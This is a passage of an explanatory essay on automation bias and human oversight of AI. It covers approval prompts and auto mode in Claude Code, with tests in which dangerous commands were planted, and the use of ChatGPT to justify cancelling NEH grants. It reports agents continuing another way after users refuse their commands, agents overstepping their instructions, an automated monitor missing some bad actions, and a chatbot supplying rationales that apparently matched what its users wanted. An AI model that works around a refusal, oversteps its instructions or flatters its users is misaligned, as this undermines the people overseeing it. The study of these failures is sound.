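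Rare errors are the hardest to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people consistently made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Similarly, in the third chatbot experiment, after feedback had confirmed four correct answers in a row, two thirds of the students gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of. Trusting a source with a good record is often sensible, but it leaves people unprepared for the source's next mistake. With a better model, a reviewer therefore has to catch a larger share of the errors to be useful, but will probably catch a smaller share.

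When errors occur may matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A vendor's demonstration usually starts with cases the software handles well, much as the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students used the same flight simulator. Flying in pairs rather than alone did not significantly reduce either kind of error. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, or telling students during training that they must check each one. Other students learned about errors of commission and omission and how to prevent them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced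 events.

The pairs may have failed because the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, but a second reviewer in an office usually has other work too. Training also has limits. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did badly with flawed advice despite 20 hours of instruction, though the training may still have helped, since the trial included no untrained physicians to compare them with.

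Making people accountable has had mixed results. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

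Explanations often don't help. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust either. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on automation bias to AI code reviewers, summarises the broader research as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. For example, a clerk can check "The account number differs from the one in the supplier's file" in seconds, whereas "This invoice is consistent with the supplier's usual pattern" mostly gives the clerk a reason to stop checking.

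Another approach is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Reviewers then have their own answer to compare with the machine's, so they can at least see when the two disagree. The pathologists, the cadets and the students who talked to GPT-4.5 all worked this way, with very different results. In the chatbot experiments, many people abandoned their first answer once the model argued against it. Deciding first also takes about as long as doing the work without the machine, so a firm that required it for every invoice would lose most of the time the software was supposed to save. The firm could instead require it for a random sample, or only for large payments.

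Feedback had the largest effect in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Among students whose model had been wrong four times, feedback lowered the share who gave up a right answer from 48% to 21%. Among those whose model had been right four times, it raised the share from 38% to 67%. A firm's reviewers can therefore get prompt feedback on an accurate model and still miss its rare mistakes. Feedback may also come later at work than it did in the experiments, where students learned the correct answer immediately. A clerk may not hear about a fraudulent invoice for weeks, and a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

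## Approval prompts and how carefully users read them

If the wrapper shows an approval prompt before every tool call, the model only makes recommendations, and the system stays at level 5 of the automation scale, however capable the model is. This gives the user real control only if they read the prompts.

Most of the evidence on whether people read approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's documentation. Most users' sessions started in this mode until August 2026.

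Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a single line of raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. Programmers can often judge such a line, but other people typically can't. Even programmers may learn little from a short command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

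Refusing a request also restricts an agent less than users may assume. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others about the permissions they give to agents. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued the task in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits behind the refusals. Agents normally try another approach after a refusal, which is often what the user wants, but refusing one command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the whole plan.

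### How users switch the prompts off

People who see the same kind of prompt many times tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

Users can avoid the prompts in several ways, each of which lets one decision authorise many later actions, as auto-accept does in business software. An allow-rule lets the wrapper run any command that matches a pattern without asking. A narrow rule might cover only `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. A rule that covers every command starting with `python` is much broader, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can do on that computer. Users can also press "don't ask again" in a prompt, or turn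 on bypass mode, which removes nearly all the prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how common these shortcuts had become. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who had written a rule had in effect allowed any command. At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or pressed "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

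The 62% includes people who did this once, perhaps in a throwaway project, so the 25% is a better guide to everyday use. But the 25% leaves out sessions that started with approval prompts turned on but had broad allow-rules, where the user would have seen few prompts.

Accident reports show the same habits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). The reports cover only cases that someone thought worth reporting, so they show how damage happens but not how often.

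Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. The "Don't ask again" option has this weakness because the users most likely to press it are those who have seen too many prompts, and they may be reading with the least care at that point.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its March article. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the rate is weak evidence for it.

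Suppose that one approval prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous and that the user wants all the others to go ahead. A perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of the prompts and stops every dangerous action. A user who always presses "yes" approves 100%, only a tenth of a percentage point more, but stops no dangerous actions.

Real users refuse about 30 prompts in 1,000. If only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of the refused requests are harmless, and the user probably didn't want those steps or preferred to do them differently. The approval rate doesn't show whether the dangerous request is among the 30. The rise in that rate from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have become better at proposing things they wanted.

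Anthropic also compares permission prompts with the plans Claude Code can write before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans. This shows that many users read what the agent gives them when it is in plain language and concerns the direction of the work. The rate is weaker evidence of how they treat permission prompts, because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes to it. A careful user might therefore reject that many plans but hardly any commands.

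Users differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) Most (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. If this selective checking were enough, users who read routine prompts carelessly would still stop the rare dangerous one.

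### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested this directly in an experiment it reported with the August figures. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval did not cause anything dangerous to run.

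The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. An automated check, in which a second AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, so having a person read every prompt in addition to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

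These testers may have been less careful than ordinary users. They were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command would not have harmed anything they cared about, and they may have assumed that a study would not let them do real damage. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The drop during a session may also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read.

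Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was announcing that the automated check would replace prompts by default. It reported how many dangerous commands the testers caught but not how many harmless ones they refused, so the experiment measures only one of the two error rates in the review formula. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

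### Why other studies find more careful users

Two studies by researchers outside Anthropic found much higher catch rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each approve or refuse 12 requests from a simulated agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

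| Test | Bad requests | Share that reviewers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted command | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that explains the combined effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, user approves every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

One likely reason for the difference is how often bad requests appeared, since rare errors are the hardest to catch. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many good ones, which is closer to real use. The tasks also differed. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words, and users might have welcomed some of the extra actions. For instance, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was not necessarily careless.

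Hossain and colleagues show that the content of an approval prompt affects how often reviewers approve unsafe requests. In one of their scenarios, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent has put full invoice rows in the file. The prompt shows an approved recipient and an unremarkable file, so even an attentive reader has no reason to refuse. With short, conventional prompts like this, reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when the prompt also included the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. Rearranging the same facts around one sentence about the combined effect lowered the rate to 24.2%, but with only 20 people per group, this last improvement could be due to chance.

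The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the most informative one, or about 27 versus 55 minutes over 100 prompts. Reviewers given the most informative prompt also refused more harmless requests, 17 of 120 compared with 10. A well-designed prompt can make people more careful, but users will still develop approval fatigue if a tool shows them hundreds of prompts.

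Asking less often did not make Yan's participants more careful either. In one version, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and sent only ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants stopped 53.9% of these excessive actions, no better than the group that was asked to approve every action. In another version, participants first set their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

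### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Approving each action in advance is only one way to supervise an agent. A user can also watch it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that Claude Code users do more of this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over the same kind of range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

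Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and reported that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, because interruptions nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in every hundred.

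Users' reasons for interrupting agents are good evidence that they still steer them, but provide little evidence that they are protecting themselves. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons that Anthropic lists.

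Both trends have other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, so new users had it unless they changed a setting. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges, and those who reach 750 sessions presumably found the agent reliable enough to keep using. The figures for Anthropic's own staff look more like growing trust than closer watching. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

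The February study also examined nearly a million tool calls through Anthropic's public API, the interface that other companies use to build agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%), although complex tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong.

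If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, users can usually watch the agent and correct its mistakes afterward. But if irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as sending messages to customers. In those jobs the user has to interrupt before the agent acts, and a user who is reading something else will be too late.

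Experienced users therefore seem to have given up less effective oversight than feared, mainly because the prompts provided so little. If a tired user catches only one dangerous command in 20, switching off the prompts removes very little protection. Anthropic's more hopeful reading is right that users still direct the work, but they do so between steps or after the fact. When approval is automatic, no person checks individual commands before they run, and the interruption figures don't show that anything else checks them instead.

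### The automated check that replaced the prompt

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. The second model, called the classifier, checks most other actions against what the user asked for and a list of actions to block, such as mass deletions or sending confidential data to outsiders. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

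Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and small-team plans on 14 August. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps, which brought it to people who don't write code. According to the documentation, interactive command-line sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that handle US medical records. On the automation scale, the typical session has moved from level 5 to about level 7, where the computer acts and then reports.

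The classifier also makes mistakes. The table gives the share of bad actions it missed in Anthropic's published tests. The versions and test difficulty varied, so the rows don't form a trend.

| Test set | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions (March) | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside (March) | 5.7% |
| The 1,053 planted commands (August) | 11% |
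| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, before and after improvements (August) | 12%, then 7% |

The first row is the most relevant to ordinary use because its cases were real, but 17% is only about nine of the 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The classifier seldom interrupts normal work, having blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had been using bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command.

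Evidence from real use agrees with the results from the planted commands but is harder to interpret. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and verifies each action when working on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain such harm more often because they include more of the risky work.

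Users still set the limits of the agent's permission. They can write rules that always block a kind of action or always require a prompt for it. They can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't upload changes), and the classifier will enforce it until they lift it. But the limit may be lost if the wrapper shortens the history and drops that message, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must hold. Users can also approve a blocked action by naming it specifically. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

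Several of the people in Vorwerck's article don't let the agent send messages to others without their approval. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. These are satisfied customers chosen by the vendor, but their rule is sensible because, unlike a change to a file under version control, a message can't be undone once a colleague has read it.

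Another safeguard, the agent's own requests for clarification, has also become weaker. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. Anthropic described these stops as an important kind of oversight. Auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. By Anthropic's count, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The Nuro engineer started one agent at ten in the evening and it worked until five, leaving him three finished proposals to review in the morning, after the actions that produced them had already run.

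## Officials and private users who carry out a model's answers

A question-answering model can affect the world without a wrapper or auto-accept rule if people carry out its answers. They may cancel a payment because of an answer, or send a message that the model drafted. The model's developer can't prevent this by withholding tools from the model, because people take the actions themselves.

### From a spreadsheet to 1,400 cancelled grants

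The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and similar projects. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the agency had awarded, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge, McMahon (2026), traced the cancellations through emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

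In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but nobody cancelled any grants at this stage.

On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new cost-cutting office under the president. Fox and Cavanaugh were both in their twenties, and neither had experience awarding grants or judging humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The day after the meeting,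 the agency sent the two men its staff's ratings.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and gave a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

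The words "at all" set a very low bar, since almost any project about people has some connection to diversity or inclusion. These are some of the grants for which the answer was "Yes":

| Purpose of the grant | ChatGPT's explanation, in short |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
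| Replacing a North Carolina museum's heating and ventilation | Better preservation gives diverse audiences more access |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | It recognises those veterans' contributions |

The answers were also inconsistent. ChatGPT answered "No" for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, on the grounds that it focused on veterans. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, found that ChatGPT had flagged two of the 11 grants for heating and ventilation equipment in the spreadsheet.

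McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the two men wanted and supplied reasons to match. This is speculation, but a second version of the prompt makes it more plausible. It told ChatGPT to answer from the perspective of someone looking for DEI grants, according to ABC News' *2 DOGE staffers say 'no' regrets for people losing income* (2026).

Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to the list of court exhibits from the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the associations that sued (ACLS 2026). Rogelberg gives 1,163, which probably includes the heading, since the descriptions fill rows 2 to 1163 of the spreadsheet. ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of the descriptions, or 91%. The often-quoted figure of 97% is the share of active grants that DOGE cancelled. It put about 1,477 on its cancellation lists and spared about 40.

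Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he objected that wherever the rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he told Fox that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

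Fox and Cavanaugh had also been hurrying McDonald. The day before, Fox had written that they were "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to save time. Fox sent most of the cancellation notices on 2 April, from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The version that McMahon quotes mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a grant holder who received it could not dispute ChatGPT's answer about their project.

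In the experiments on automation bias, reviewers could reject bad advice but often failed to notice that it was bad. McDonald noticed in at least some cases, but it made no difference because his approval was a formality. The people who had asked ChatGPT the question also controlled the final list.

### Whose answers they were

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by penalising grant holders for viewpoints and political associations that the government disliked. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as reasons to cancel grants. DOGE also had no legal authority over the agency's grants.

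The government had suggested that any discrimination by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented case citations in a brief. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and neither Fox nor the government could point to one grant that Fox had kept because he read ChatGPT's explanation and disagreed with it. She concluded that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own.

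By her reasoning, the violation was cancelling grants on forbidden grounds, and it would have been the same if Fox had written every rationale himself. Her reasoning therefore doesn't forbid officials to use a chatbot, and it doesn't depend on the chatbot's answers being wrong. Fox testified that he agreed with several of them, including the one that flagged a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans. He explained that the documentary focused on a single race.

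The public learned about ChatGPT's role only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them described the use of AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

The judgment permanently bars the government from giving the cancellations any effect, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). It does not directly order the agency to pay, and McMahon wrote that grant holders might need to sue separately in another court to enforce payment. Some of the damage is hard to reverse because several scholars had taken leave or turned down other work to take up their grants.

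The dispute is now before the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the court is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection. The scholarly associations are also appealing McMahon's 2025 dismissal of their claims about closed offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

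### Whether DOGE had already decided

There is good evidence that Fox and Cavanaugh had already made up their minds and used ChatGPT only to supply reasons. On the day they first met the agency's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants awarded under President Biden, with about $322 million still unspent, and suggested that the government could presumably take the money back. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with as clean a slate as possible. Fox also ran his keyword searches before he used ChatGPT, and he testified that he used it "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI.

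A "No" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. ChatGPT answered "No" for 105 grants, but by Rogelberg's count, DOGE kept only 42 of all the grants it had put to ChatGPT, so it must have cancelled at least 63 despite a "No". McDonald objected to this kind of cancellation in his email.

A "Yes" from ChatGPT had more effect, because Cavanaugh agreed in his testimony that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep. The agency's staff had found no connection to DEI in many of the grants that ChatGPT flagged, so ChatGPT's answers gave DOGE a reason to cancel them that the staff's review had not. McMahon found that the final lists combined ChatGPT's list with the staff's. This fits Cavanaugh's testimony better than the claim in ACLS (2026) that DOGE used ChatGPT's list in place of the staff's.

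It is hard to tell how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. McMahon wrote that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 flagged grants because of the DEI label alone, but she also found that it had targeted grants because they dated from the Biden years. Either ground was enough to make the cancellations unlawful, so she did not need to separate their effects. Most of the grants would probably have been cancelled anyway, since 97% of active grants were cancelled, including dozens that ChatGPT had cleared.

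The sceptic is therefore probably right about most of the outcome, but ChatGPT still changed how DOGE reached it. It let two people with no background in the humanities produce more than a thousand individual explanations in under three weeks. Together these looked like a review of each grant, and McDonald had to argue against them one at a time.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Fox and Cavanaugh used the model to pursue an aim of their own. In other offices, the reviewer has no preferred answer but has too little time to reach one different from the model's.

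Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check bills against a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. When a diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who could deny a whole batch at once. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These figures come from internal company records that Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained for *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to handle 50 claims.

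At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Spending five minutes on each patient's file would have taken 25,000 hours. The doctors may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but not many, so they must have missed almost every mistake that they could find only by opening the file.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting program and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that no one went without treatment because of it, since patients had already received the care. A fixed list of codes is indeed much simpler than a language model, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. If nobody reads the file, the doctor's role is nearly the same whether a list or a language model proposes the denial.

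Patients could appeal, which moved the checking to the people who knew least about how Cigna had reached its decision. When the company considered adding one test to the program in 2014, it estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal.

### When rejecting takes longer than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what officials should do next about people who may face removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals and other documents about it through freedom of information requests. Booth (2024) described them for The Guardian in *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say*. Officials can accept a recommendation by clicking a button, without explaining why, but to reject one they have to write an explanation and tick boxes to indicate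 their reasons.

The Home Office says that the program follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, and that an official remains responsible for every decision. Even if both statements are true, the form can still push officials towards accepting the program's output. RealPage's software put similar pressure on property managers, who had to justify each rent they rejected, but in immigration cases the person affected may lose their home rather than just pay more for it.

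When rejecting a model's recommendation takes more work than accepting it, officials may accept recommendations they doubt. Suppose an official would spend up to 20 minutes to stop a wrong recommendation, and rejecting one requires a form that takes five minutes to fill in. Rejecting is then worthwhile only if the official thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the recommendation is wrong (5 divided by 20). If the form takes 15 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. A longer form therefore leaves more doubts unrecorded, even if the official reads each case just as carefully.

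A heavy workload makes this worse. An official with 60 cases to clear in a day has time to reject a few of the model's answers at 15 minutes each, but rejecting ten would take two and a half hours. If managers count completed cases, the most sceptical official will look like the slowest.

Because rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it, acceptance rates are also a less reliable measure of the program's accuracy. If officials accept 95% of recommendations, the department may conclude that the program is right 95% of the time, even though officials accepted some only because rejecting them was too much work. Approval rates for permission prompts have the same weakness.

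Asking officials to explain why they reject a recommendation helps developers find faults and discourages officials from overruling the program on a whim. The department could get the same benefit by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation, or by asking for reasons for rejections and a random sample of acceptances. This would take time, but it would remove the incentive to agree. The design alone doesn't show how often officials accept recommendations they doubt. To find out, the department would have to plant known errors among the cases, as Anthropic did with its testers, or have a second official decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation.

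### A man who promised to do whatever GPT-4 said

Some private users follow a model's answers by choice, without managers or forms pushing them to. In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall announced an experiment on Twitter. He told the model that it was "HustleGPT", an entrepreneurial AI with $100, and that it had to make as much money as possible without breaking the law. He offered to be its link to the physical world and promised, "I will do everything you say," ruling out only manual labour.

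GPT-4 proposed a website that would recommend environmentally friendly products and earn commission on sales. Fall bought a web address, set up a site called Green Gadget Guru, generated a logo from a description GPT-4 had written, and spent part of the budget on advertising, as GPT-4 advised. After each step he reported the results and the remaining cash, and asked what to do next.

Fall did a wrapper's job by hand. The version of ChatGPT he used could not browse the web or spend money, but with his help it could register a website and buy advertisements. He had also authorised every later step in advance, much like a user who turns on auto-accept.

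Unlike a program, Fall carried out GPT-4's answers slowly enough to leave time to notice a bad idea, and he could break his promise at any point. He also filled in details that GPT-4 had left vague, which makes it hard to say how much of the work was the model's.

The experiment shows that a model with no tools can direct a series of purchases if one person is willing to carry them out. It proves very little as a business test. Fall's posts attracted a huge audience, and within days his followers had invested thousands of dollars, far more than the site earned. They were paying to take part in a story about an AI entrepreneur. Other people copied the idea, but those who failed had less reason to post about it.

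### Claude users who regretted acting on its advice

Few people make such a promise openly, but some come close in ordinary conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two universities. They used Claude models to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Automated tools analysed the text so the researchers did not have to read private conversations.

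The study defines disempowerment as a loss of contact with one's own judgement and distinguishes three forms. The table shows the rates of conversations with a severe *potential* for each form.

| Form | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's unfounded theory | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude tells a user that their partner is manipulative, and the user adopts that verdict | About 1 in 2,100 |
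| Distorted actions | Claude writes a message to a partner, and the user sends it unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, depending on the form. Even the rarest severe form would occur about 170 times per million conversations, and services such as Claude's handle a large number of conversations.

These rates measure how often the classifier flagged conversations that could lead someone to act against their own values, not how many people were harmed. In most of these conversations, nobody can tell what the user did next. The rates also leave out the far larger number of people who follow a chatbot's advice sensibly, for instance by trying a recipe or fixing a tap. The classifier also makes mistakes, which matter more because the conversations it is meant to detect are so rare.

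Some users came back and described what they had done. Several had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it because the words didn't sound like them. One wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition." These users had usually asked for the advice, often repeatedly, and Claude had supplied complete scripts without asking for their own view. The study doesn't describe Claude as pushing them towards a goal of its own.

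Their regret contrasts with the ratings in a separate set of conversations, which users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In that set, conversations with a potential for disempowerment received better ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs. They stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, perhaps because those users still held the beliefs.

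Developers use ratings to improve their models. A person who wants to be told what to do is likely to be pleased with a confident answer, and will usually rate it before finding out how the advice turns out. A model trained mainly on such ratings could become more willing to write a user's whole message, even if many users would later wish it had asked them what they wanted to say.

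## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

In many places, people have rights when a computer decides something important about them, such as whether they get a loan. Those rights would give little protection if a company could avoid them by calling the computer's output a recommendation, so courts and lawmakers have had to say when a recommendation counts as a decision. They don't use the word "agent", but their tests cover models whose output organisations follow so reliably that the model is, in practice, acting.

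### A refused loan in Germany

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can also contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

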